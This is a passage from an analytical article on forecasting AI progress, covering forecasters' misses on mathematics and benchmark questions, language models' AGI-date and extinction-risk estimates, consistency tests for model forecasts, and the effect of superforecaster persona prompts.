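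Alexander doesn't name the forecasters or the platform, and no public forecast from that summer seems to match the description exactly. Several come close, but their periods and definitions of success differ.

- A Metaculus question by two users, clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, had a community forecast of 1% for a solution before July 2025. No AI solved one by then.
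- On another, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), 230 forecasters gave 38% in November 2025. This question has no deadline in 2026, and it compares AI with human mathematicians.
- Traders on a play-money market, Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, gave 27% in May 2026. The title says the end of 2028, but the market closes at the end of 2027.
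- For Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 in June 2026, and a 26.5% chance before 2030. The AI has to work independently, and a mathematics journal has to publish the proof after peer review.

The last two can be converted into rough forecasts for 2026 by assuming that the chance is the same every month. Manifold's 27% over about 19 months becomes 11% for the rest of 2026, and Metaculus's 26.5% over about 42 months becomes 5%. If forecasters expected AI to keep improving, the figures for 2026 should be lower. Alexander's 5% is therefore a believable summary of what human forecasters thought, although the Metaculus figure comes from only 17 people.

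The claim about AI forecasters has less support, since none of these forecasts came from an AI system. AI systems might well have agreed with the humans. On Astral Codex Ten's question about respiratory infections, Preseen's system gave 8.8%, FutureSearch's gave 7%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The two systems also put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centers, at 1% and 2.2%. Nobody can score either set of answers yet.

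Taking the 5% at face value, the Brier score is

(0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025

which is close to the worst possible. A forecaster who had said 27% would have scored 0.53.

As with LEAP's version of the question, the score depends heavily on what "solve" means. If the summer question required an official decision on the prize, it will resolve No for 2026 because of the two-year wait, and the 5% forecast will score an excellent 0.0025. Alexander evidently uses "solve" in the ordinary sense, in which AI solved the problem in September and the forecast was badly wrong.

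### How much one miss proves

An excellent forecaster can still get a terrible score on a single question. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes many 5% forecasts, one in twenty of the events will happen, and each of those forecasts will have a Brier score of 0.9025. The rest will score 0.0025 each, so the average across all the forecasts will be 0.0475.

Even one event that forecasters gave a 5% chance is some evidence against their calibration if it happens. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the forecasters are calibrated, and thinks that if they are not, the events they call 5% really happen 30% of the time. After one such event, the weight is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the forecasters being calibrated and 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030 for them not being calibrated. The reader's confidence in the forecasters should therefore drop from 90% to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.030) = 60%.

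But this calculation assumes the reader picked the question before knowing the answer. Alexander chose this example because it was a miss. Among twenty unrelated 5% forecasts, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so a writer who looks for a miss will usually find one. Few people would write about the 1% forecast for July 2025, which was correctly low and has a Brier score of 0.0001. Judging the forecasters properly would require all their AI forecasts from the same period, including those on events that did not happen.

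### How much several misses prove

Alexander claims more broadly that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, and Todd lists many cases. Several misses are harder to dismiss than one, but they are not independent evidence if they have the same cause.

One such cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks onto a single scale of capability. All the models that set new records on that scale after October 2024 were reasoning models, and a forecaster extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. Anyone who didn't foresee this change would have forecast too low on mathematics, programming and science questions alike. The mathematical results of 2026 were also clustered in time. According to djbinder, AI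 solved dozens of open problems within a few months, alone or with people.

In an invented example, two calibrated forecasters each make twenty forecasts of 5%. The first forecaster's questions are unrelated, while the second's are all about AI and depend on whether progress that year is fast or slow. A fast year has a 10% chance of occurring and gives each event a 41% chance of happening. In a slow year, each event has a 1% chance. The overall chance of each event is 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05, so both forecasters' 5% forecasts are exactly right.

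| | Unrelated questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of events that happen | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one happens | 64% | 26% |
| Chance that five or more happen | 0.3% | 9.6% |

Five misses out of twenty would be nearly conclusive evidence against the first forecaster. The second would miss that many in about one year out of ten even if its forecasting were sound. The AI forecaster usually looks better than the other one, but occasionally looks hopeless.

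Related misses can still count heavily against a forecaster if one of them was very unlikely. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the superforecasters had four AI misses. Multiplying their probabilities as if the results were independent gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, which is far too low for such closely linked results. But however closely linked they were, all four together could not be more likely than the least likely one, the Olympiad gold medal, so the superforecasters' own forecasts imply a chance of at most 2.3%, or about 1 in 43.

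Repeated misses over time are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than many misses at once. In the example, after five or more events, the AI forecaster should conclude that this was almost certainly a fast year. If the next year looked the same, the right forecast for similar events would be about 41%, and a shared cause could not explain the mistake of forecasting 5% again. Human forecasters have had several such rounds since 2022 and have raised their forecasts, but many of the newer ones were still too low.

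AI forecasting systems don't yet have a record like this. Their two clearest misses are the OSWorld date and the reported 5% for a Millennium Prize Problem. Both date from the spring and summer of 2026, when AI was improving unusually fast, and the six models that missed the OSWorld date were all wrong about the same event, so together the misses amount to little more than one observation. They are in the same direction as the human misses, but they can't show whether models are better or worse than people at predicting AI. It would be more revealing to see what the same systems forecast for the Riemann hypothesis in October, after the Navier–Stokes proof had given them a reason to update.

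## What models say about when AGI will arrive, and how to test it

Researchers can check a forecast about a benchmark record or a mathematical proof within months, but they may have to wait decades to check a model's date for AGI. In the meantime, they can compare models' dates with people's and look for faults in a forecast that they can detect before the outcome is known.

### Sixteen models in 2024

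Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *AI Predicts AGI*, made the first systematic attempt. In July 2024 they asked 16 leading models for the probability of AGI by late 2030. The prompt told each model to act as a superforecaster, supplied a base rate of 1%, and asked for a statistical model as well as reasons. AGI would count as achieved if an AI did any one of these things:

- win a journalism prize under a human pen name, with no human editing
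- discover an unexpected cancer treatment while working with researchers who don't know it is an AI
- run a multinational company for a full financial year without human intervention, with record profits

The models' probabilities ranged from 3% (Reka-Core) to 47.6% (pplx-70b-online). The paper's abstract attributes the 47.6% to GPT-4o and gives a median of 12.5%, but the detailed results put GPT-4o at 45% and the median at 12.25%.

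The 1% in the prompt probably kept many of the answers low. Ten of the 16 models used a Bayesian method, and most of those started from the 1%. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an event by a factor that reflects the strength of the evidence. Reka-Core went from 1% to 3%, which takes a factor of about 3, while pplx-70b-online went from 1% to 47.6%, which takes a factor of about 90. Both described their method this way, so their factors differed about thirtyfold. The basis for the 1% is also unclear, since there are no past cases of AGI to count.

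With no outcome to score the forecasts against, Davide and colleagues had each model rate all 16 forecasts, including its own, from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as how well the forecast explained its reasoning and whether its statistical model was complex enough. The average grade was 4.2. The researchers report strong agreement among the graders, but their reliability figure of 0.79, where 1 is perfect, is for the average of all 16 graders. The standard conversion formula gives a reliability of about 0.19 for a single grader. DBRX-Instruct and Mixtral rated their own forecasts almost a fifth higher than the other models did, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated its own 40% lower.

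A forecast could earn high grades for being thorough and well explained, whether or not it was accurate. The model pplx-70b-online received the top grade for its forecast of 47.6%, which was the furthest from the expert survey that the researchers used for comparison.

### Did the models agree with experts?

Davide and colleagues describe the models' median of 12% as closely aligned with expert opinion. The expert figure comes from the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, whose combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027. The two percentages are close, but they are for different years and different events.

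The difference in years is easy to adjust for roughly. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, puts the researchers' estimate at 25% by about 2032. A straight line from 10% in 2027 to 25% in 2032 gives 19% in 2030, about one and a half times the models' median.

The difference in definitions is harder to deal with. HLMI requires machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, while the models' question required only that an AI's unedited work win a journalism prize, a far lower technical bar. But somebody would have to enter that work for a prize, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible. It isn't clear which event should be more likely, so similar percentages are close to a coincidence. The researchers concede that using the survey to measure the models' performance would "not even be appropriate", because the experts had received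 different instructions.

Even if the models' forecasts matched the experts' perfectly, that would show only that the models shared the experts' opinion. AI researchers have a poor record of predicting dates. According to 80,000 Hours, those surveyed in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. A model that agreed with researchers that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in 2054 would have been 28 years off.

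A model can also agree with experts by repeating them. The survey was public before the models answered, and seven of the 16 models drew on earlier AGI predictions, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029. If a model's answer just summarizes published opinion, its agreement with that opinion adds no evidence about AGI.

### Newer dates from models

Later attempts to get AGI dates from models are mostly informal. Opper, an AI software company, publishes debates in which several models vote and can change their votes after reading one another's arguments. Its *Predict the probability that AGI will be achieved* asked how likely AGI was by the end of 2026, counting systems that had not been made public. Five of six models settled on 10%, and Claude Opus 5 gave 4% to 6%. The five matching estimates aren't independent, since GPT-5.6 Sol lowered its estimate to 10% after reading Claude's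 argument.

The models' answers about when AGI will arrive depended on the choices they were given. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, models voted for 2028, 2029 and 2030. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, four of five chose "after 2030". At least three models took part in both. Kimi K2.5 favored 2028 each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro voted for 2029 in the debate and Claude Opus 4.6 for 2030, but both chose "after 2030" in the poll. When Opper offered ranges instead, four of six models chose five to ten years and two chose ten to twenty. The models that chose "after 2030" may have used a stricter definition of AGI, because some of the reasoning in the poll required AGI to make novel scientific discoveries and work in the physical world.

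*Value Leakage* (2026), a paper on how models' values affect their answers, includes a model's written reasoning that gives an idea of where such numbers come from. Asked a question that depended on AGI arriving before 2035, the model recalled that Metaculus forecasts had moved much closer and that prediction markets often gave AGI a meaningful probability. It then settled on "maybe 35-55% depending on definition".

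### 241 models on the risk from AI

The largest study of how models answer open questions about AI is about risk, not dates. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kauk took the question word for word from the 2023 survey of AI researchers and put it to each model on November 6, 2026, without web access, five times at each reasoning setting the model offered.

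| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' spread is narrow partly because each model's figure is an average of five answers, while each researcher gave only one. Based on the reliability figures Kauk reports, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of roughly 5.8 points, which is still only a quarter of the researchers' spread.

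Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, as shaped by the developers' later training. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The risk estimates from models released after early March 2026 were closer together than those from older models, but no higher. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates, although the maximum setting raised the upper end of the models' stated 90% ranges by 2.7 points.

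More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This fits less well with the idea that models only repeat what they have read. But the price comparison can't show whether the more expensive models understand something about AI that cheaper ones miss or have absorbed more of what worried researchers write.

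Agreement among models on when AGI will arrive deserves little weight, because the models probably share many of their errors. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.8, the average of all 241 would be about as accurate as the average of 1.25 independent forecasters. The wide spread of the researchers' forecasts better reflects how uncertain the date is.

### What people currently expect

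People's dates for AGI range from the next few years to the next century, partly because each group answered a different question.

| Who | When asked | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | "AGI", not clearly defined | 2 to 5 years away |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply (HLMI) | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
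| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | A four-part test that includes robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | If before 2100: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | If before 2100: 50% by 2047 |
| 16 models | July 2024 | Any one of three feats | 12% by late 2030 |

The figures for company leaders and Metaculus come from 80,000 Hours, and the two LEAP rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute. The LEAP dates apply only if the panel agrees on AGI before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the chance attached to each date by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

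Some individual forecasters expect major milestones much sooner. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in its next update, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

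These dates have moved both earlier and later. Of the named forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier in 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The median date on Metaculus went from 50 years away in 2020 to a few years away, then moved later by two years in the year to February 2026.

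The dates of 2028 to 2030 from Opper's debate are earlier than the Metaculus median and much earlier than LEAP's. They are closest to the company leaders' dates. But nobody has asked models LEAP's question, so we cannot tell how much of the gap with LEAP comes from the models and how much from different definitions of AGI.

### How much the wording matters

The two researcher forecasts in the table come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. One question was about all tasks and the other about all occupations. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation of labor also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. 80,000 Hours finds the gap puzzling, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and suggests that some respondents may not have thought carefully about the questions.

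Sarma and colleagues report that changing a question's wording can shift researchers' estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same. Question writers can ask for the probability of AGI by a given year, or for the year by which AGI has a given probability. The 2023 survey used both formats to reduce the bias from either one.

The Metaculus definition of AGI can be too strict or too lenient, according to 80,000 Hours. Its robotics requirement could keep the question from resolving Yes until long after AI can do most office work. But the definition doesn't require AI to carry out long projects or make scientific discoveries, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

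LEAP's definition is more detailed: AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. However, a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own post sets a higher bar, describing the target as beating "the top human performance".

Davide et al. and Kauk each used a single prompt, so neither study shows how much rewording would have changed the models' answers. A simple experiment would ask the same models when AI will be able to perform every task and, in a separate conversation, when it will be able to perform every occupation. A model that put the second date about 70 years after the first would probably be repeating the survey's results, because little else would produce a gap of that size.

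### Checking whether a model's forecasts fit together

Researchers can detect some forecasting errors without knowing when AGI will arrive. If a model gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2035, at least one number is wrong, because any AGI that arrives by 2030 will also have arrived by 2035.

In an invented example, a tester asks a model six questions, each in a separate conversation, about whether an AI will independently complete software projects lasting several weeks by the end of 2027.

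| Question | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2030? | 20% |
| AGI by the end of 2035? | 45% |
| No AGI by the end of 2035? | 60% |
| Will AI reach the milestone? | 60% |
| If it does, AGI by the end of 2035? | 50% |
| If it does not, AGI by the end of 2035? | 10% |

The first two answers are consistent, because 20% is less than 45%. The second and third are not, because AGI either arrives by 2035 or it doesn't, so their probabilities should add up to 100% rather than 105%. Someone could profit from this by selling the model two bets at the prices its answers imply, each paying $1 if it wins. The bet on AGI by 2035 would sell for 45 cents and the bet against it for 60 cents, so the seller would collect $1.05 and pay out $1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book, and one exists whenever a set of probabilities breaks the rules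 of probability.

The last three answers imply another figure for 2035:

0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.34

This is 11 points below the 45% the model gave directly. To keep the 45%, the model would have to raise the chance of the milestone to 87.5% or raise one of the conditional forecasts. You can't tell from logic alone which of these forecasts to change.

Models often fail such tests. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten rules of this kind. It counted a failure when a model's probabilities were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the tests that compared an event with its opposite. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer system, GPT-5.1 with web search, and found violations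 of all three kinds of rule it checked.

Not every study finds a serious problem. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models handle mutually exclusive and nested questions reliably. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally break Bayes' rule when they update probabilities, but follow it far more closely when they can reason at length and run code.

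Human experts can fail these checks too. In the 2023 researcher survey, the typical answers were a 25% chance that AI could do every task by the early 2030s but only a 5% chance that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Every task includes those in a researcher's job, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first, allowing for a difference of about a year in the dates. Different people may have answered the two questions, but a combined forecast should also be consistent.

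### Whether consistent forecasts are more accurate

A consistent forecast can still be badly wrong. Another imaginary model could answer the six questions with 1%, 2%, 98%, 60%, 3% and 0.5%, or with 70%, 90%, 10%, 60%, 96% and 81%. Both sets of answers are perfectly consistent, but AGI by 2035 is very unlikely under the first set and very likely under the second. A model could also pass several of the tests by answering 50% to everything.

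Models that forecast more consistently also tend to forecast more accurately. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns and measured each model's inconsistency by how much a bettor could be sure to win against it. Consistency and accuracy, as measured by Brier score, had a rank correlation of 0.91. But the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so much more consistent models were only slightly more accurate. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the forecasts ten times less consistent, so a model's result also depends on how the tester words the prompt.

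Paleka and colleagues measured how closely violations of each rule tracked Brier scores. The correlation was highest for the rule about conditional forecasts, at 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that broke it more were slightly more accurate. Part of the pattern arises because stronger models tend to be better at both logic and forecasting.

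All those questions resolved within months. To test whether the pattern holds over longer periods, Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028 and built 3,000 consistency tests from them. Once the questions resolve, researchers can check whether the models that were more consistent in 2024 were also more accurate about events four years away. Four years is still much shorter than the wait until most of the AGI dates.

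Making a model's forecasts consistent doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to obey particular consistency rules, and the forecasts improved on those rules but not reliably on other rules or in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of correcting inconsistent forecasts on ForecastBench questions.

| Repair | Change in rule violations | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
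|---|---|---|
| An untrained language model reconciles the forecasts | −100% | +4.0% |
| A formula replaces them with consistent ones | −100% | −2.8% |
| Average of ten runs | −42% to −53% | −6.6% |
| A trained model reads the forecasts and their reasoning | −83% to −86% | −9.3% |

The two repairs that removed every violation were less accurate than the two that left some. The trained model's advantage came largely from reading the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, the improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. When two forecasts conflict, the reasoning can provide information that the numbers lack about which forecast rests on better evidence.

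A consistency test can show that a model has no stable forecast for when AGI will arrive. It could justify ignoring the 45% in the example, but not believing the 34%.

### Conditional forecasts

The two "if" questions in the example are conditional forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend them to policymakers because a plain probability of AGI doesn't show how a decision would change that probability. A government would learn more from two forecast dates for AGI, one assuming strict limits on computer chips and one assuming no such limits.

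Conditional forecasts are hard to score. If the condition never occurs, which in the example has a 40% chance, the forecast can't be scored. If it does occur, the tester still has to wait until 2035 to see whether AGI arrives. Conditional questions are therefore most useful as a test when both parts resolve soon, such as whether an AI that passes one benchmark by June will pass a harder one by December. Models may also do worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier test.

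A tester can check whether the model updates as it predicted as soon as the condition is settled. The model in the example gave AGI a 50% chance by 2035 if AI reached the milestone. Once AI reaches it, the tester can tell the same model so, add no other new information, and ask for the forecast again. If the answer is now 35%, the model did not update as it had predicted. This tests whether the model's conditional forecasts are meaningful, but not whether 50% was a good estimate.

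A conditional forecast also differs from a causal one, as Alexander explains with an example about elections and the economy. With AGI, for instance, governments might impose strict chip limits because AGI already looked close. AGI could then tend to arrive sooner when there are limits than when there aren't, even if the limits delayed it. To test causal forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. They can't do that in the real world, so a model that does well in the game may still misjudge the effect of a chip limit.

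### Short-term indicators

Another way to test a model is to ask it about events that should come before AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks, and for AI that does more than half of AI research. Kokotajlo's automated coder is a similar milestone.

Such a test bears on AGI timelines only if forecasters with early AGI dates and those with late ones would predict different values for the indicator. In May 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% success were 3.1 hours long by METR's measure, so eight hours was 1.4 doublings away. Doubling every four months would reach eight hours by late October 2026, while doubling every year would reach it in September 2027. If a model's early AGI date depends on the faster pace but it forecasts the eight-hour mark for late 2027, its two forecasts are inconsistent. A tester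 can point this out immediately and can score the eight-hour forecast within about a year.

Conditional forecasts help forecasters choose indicators. In the example, the chance of AGI by 2035 is 50% if the milestone is reached and 10% if it isn't, so the milestone is well worth watching. If both figures had been 34%, the outcome would not have changed the forecast for AGI.

Forecasts of indicators can be scored against actual outcomes, which consistency tests can't do. The six models that all predicted too late a date for the OSWorld record failed a test of this kind. But a good score only shows skill at predicting the indicator, and drawing conclusions about AGI from it still takes judgment. AI passed the LEAP experts' 2030 forecast for FrontierMath about four years early, but that doesn't mean AGI will also come four years early. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, people's accuracy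 on near-term questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk.

### Asking what a later panel will conclude

LEAP asks forecasters to estimate the chance that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. The organizers can settle this question with a vote, so they don't need an objective test of AGI or a way to measure AI's performance in every occupation.

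The forecast is then about people's opinions as well as AI. Panelists might take years to agree after the technology arrives, or they might agree too early because of a persuasive product. LEAP began as a three-year project, so someone would also need to keep its panel or a successor running for the rest of the century.

Questions that ask what share of a panel will choose an answer are easy to misreport, because that share is different from the chance that the answer is right. If a forecaster is sure that 30% of panelists will say AGI exists in 2030, the forecaster's estimate of the chance that a majority will say so is close to zero, not 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and its forum post *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error in how it had presented one of these questions.

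Testers could get results sooner by asking models to predict how experts' forecasts will change. The median LEAP expert's date was 2050 in spring 2026, so testers could ask models what it will be in spring 2027 and score the answers then. A model could do well by predicting shifts in forecasters' opinions, without knowing anything about AGI that they don't. It would at least have to beat a guess that the date will stay the same, which would have been 13 years off for the researchers' HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

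## What changes when a model is told to act as a forecaster

To get AGI forecasts, Davide and colleagues gave each model a superforecaster's role, a method and a base rate in the same prompt, so nobody can tell how much each part affected the answers.

The three parts are easier to see in short, invented prompts. Each would come before the same question: will an AI score at least 90% on a certain benchmark by the end of 2027?

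| What it adds | Invented prompt |
|---|---|
| Identity | "You are a superforecaster with an outstanding record." |
| Method | "First estimate how often benchmark records have risen this much in a year. Then list reasons for and against, and adjust." |
| Information | "The record was 41% in January 2026 and 63% in October 2026." |

Only the last prompt contains a fact about the benchmark. The method could help a model that has information about past records but would not otherwise use it. The identity, usually called a persona, supplies neither facts nor steps, so it can help only if the model is capable of good forecasting practices that it doesn't use by default. This is possible, since training text includes a lot of writing by and about good forecasters.

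Outside forecasting, telling a model to act as an expert has had mixed results. *Principled Personas* (2025) tested 2024 models on general tasks and found that expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. But as a narrow specialist, Gemma-2-27b did worse on 22% of tasks and better on only half as many.

### The persona alone

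*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested a one-sentence persona on four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B). The models answered 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, after their training cutoffs. The control prompt asked only for a probability. The persona prompt added that the model was "a highly accurate superforecaster, known for making well-calibrated predictions".

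The forecaster persona improved the Brier score by 0.001. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.012 better to 0.010 worse, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a gain similar to the 0.009 that Alur and colleagues got from search in their backtest is still possible.

The persona increased the forecasts' average distance from 50% from 13.4 to 17.1 points without making them more accurate. As with extremizing, this shift helps only if the original forecasts were too cautious.

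It would have been hard for any prompt to improve the forecasts in this test, because the models could not search for information and some questions left little room for skill, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer on December 15 than a week earlier.

In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had a November 2024 version of GPT-4o answer the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. For each of 50 quarterly rounds from 2013 to 2025, they ran the model with 2,368 personas, each a short biography, and 100 times with no biography. Within a round, every run received the same central bank press release and current economic figures, so only the biography differed.

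The errors with and without personas differed by 0.01 percentage points on average (p = 0.31). However, 44 of the 50 rounds date from 2023 or earlier, so GPT-4o may have reproduced some of the outcomes from its training data, which would leave a persona little to improve.

Iadisernia and Camassa cite a conflicting result from Hansen and colleagues, who studied the equivalent US survey using personas based on the education, jobs and employers of the real participants. Forecasts became measurably less accurate when a generic forecaster prompt replaced these personas. A biography that closely matches a real economist may also give the model some information, because the model may have read that person's published forecasts.

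### Methods

Schoenegger and colleagues tested 37 prompts against the control, then 18 longer ones in a second study. The second study also added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. These are some of the results, each with a margin of error of about 0.011.

| Prompt | What it adds | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Short superforecaster persona | Identity | −0.001 |
| Long superforecaster persona | Mainly identity | −0.002 |
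| Out of 100 similar cases, how many end in Yes? | Method | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | Method | −0.011 |
| Base rates, pros and cons, and scenarios together | Method | −0.009 |
| Odds-based steps written by superforecasters | Method | +0.023 |
| Bayesian updating, one piece of evidence at a time | Method | +0.030 |
| Write five answers and pick the best | Method | +0.033 |

Prompts about base rates did best, but the evidence for them is weak. In the main analysis, no prompt in either study was significantly better than the control after correction for multiple tests. The base-rate prompts were significantly better only in a simpler test, which treats four models' answers to the same question as independent. In the second study, a prompt that combined base rates with step-by-step reasoning had no effect.

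The last three prompts in the table did significantly worse. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the Bayesian prompt led models to imitate the form of Bayesian reasoning without doing it properly. It also pushed answers further from 50% than any other prompt, to an average distance of 19.9 points. They did not repeat the test with o1, and newer reasoning models follow Bayes' rule more closely, so this result may be out of date. The five-answer prompt made models choose one answer instead of averaging them, though averaging several forecasts usually helps.

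With the prompt written by superforecasters, the model had to estimate the odds of an event, estimate them again assuming certain related statements were true, and then give a final forecast. The prompt's poor result suggests that good forecasters can't necessarily write down a procedure that makes a model forecast well.

### Methods and information in ForecastBench

Karger and colleagues tried several prompts in the first round of ForecastBench in July 2024. Their results allow a comparison between methods and information, but they can't show what a persona does, because even the shortest prompt calls the model "an expert superforecaster". The longer "scratchpad" prompt tells a model to rephrase the question, give reasons for No and Yes, make a first forecast and then check it for overconfidence. The table gives Brier scores on the full set of 1,000 questions.

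| Model | Short prompt | Scratchpad | Scratchpad and news | Scratchpad and crowd forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.163 | 0.144 | 0.154 | 0.123 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.160 | 0.143 | 0.163 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.157 | 0.145 | 0.147 | 0.134 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.161 | 0.171 | – | 0.156 |

The scratchpad helped three of these models and hurt the fourth. The three may have improved because they had more room to reason, rather than because of the scratchpad's particular steps. A model could write up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the scratchpad, but only 50 with the short prompt. Current reasoning models have room to reason even without a scratchpad.

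News articles didn't help any of the three models with a score in that column. The crowd forecast helped all four models, but part of that gain comes from the scoring. Many market questions were still open, and Karger and colleagues scored those against the crowd's later forecast, so a model that copied the crowd's earlier forecast would usually do well.

### People with a superforecasting assistant

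A persona prompt might also help the person using the model. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this with 991 people in November 2023. The participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, including how many AI papers researchers would post to a large preprint server that month.

Each participant had one of three assistants. The first was GPT-4 Turbo with a long prompt that told it to act as a superforecaster and gave it methods such as starting from base rates. The second was the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The third was DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model, instructed not to forecast. The table gives average errors on a standardized scale, where lower is better.

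| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question | AI papers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Deliberately biased | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

People who used either version of GPT-4 Turbo were clearly more accurate than those who used the weaker model. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the superforecasting and biased versions (p = 0.39), so good forecasting advice can't explain most of the gain.

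The weaker assistant was both less capable than the other two and unwilling to forecast, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The study also had no group using GPT-4 Turbo without special instructions, which would have shown what the superforecasting prompt added, and no group working without AI. The reported 24% to 28% improvement is therefore not an improvement over people working alone.

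One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, distorted the comparison. Many participants may have confused computing power with Bitcoin's price, and the biased assistant led people to much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, people with the superforecasting assistant did better than those with the biased one (p = 0.024). Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the data, and it shows at most that good instructions work better than deliberately bad ones.

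The researchers also asked the assistants for their own forecasts. The superforecasting assistant's forecast for the number of AI papers was 55% too low, and the biased assistant's was 322% too high. The superforecasting assistant's forecasts were also too low on four of the other five questions, so its underestimates were not specific to AI.

### Simulated panels

In the European Central Bank test, forecasts hardly differed between personas. If they had varied as different people's forecasts do, a user could build a cheap panel from a single model and average its forecasts. The table gives the standard deviation of the personas' forecasts and of the human economists' forecasts in a typical round, in percentage points.

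| Forecast | 2,368 personas | Human economists |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation next year | 0.041 | 0.243 |
| Economic growth next year | 0.048 | 0.257 |
| Unemployment next year | 0.046 | 0.296 |
| Unemployment in the long term | 0.024 | 0.582 |

In the typical round, at least half of the personas gave exactly the same inflation forecast for the next year. Some of the remaining spread is probably just randomness in how a model generates text.

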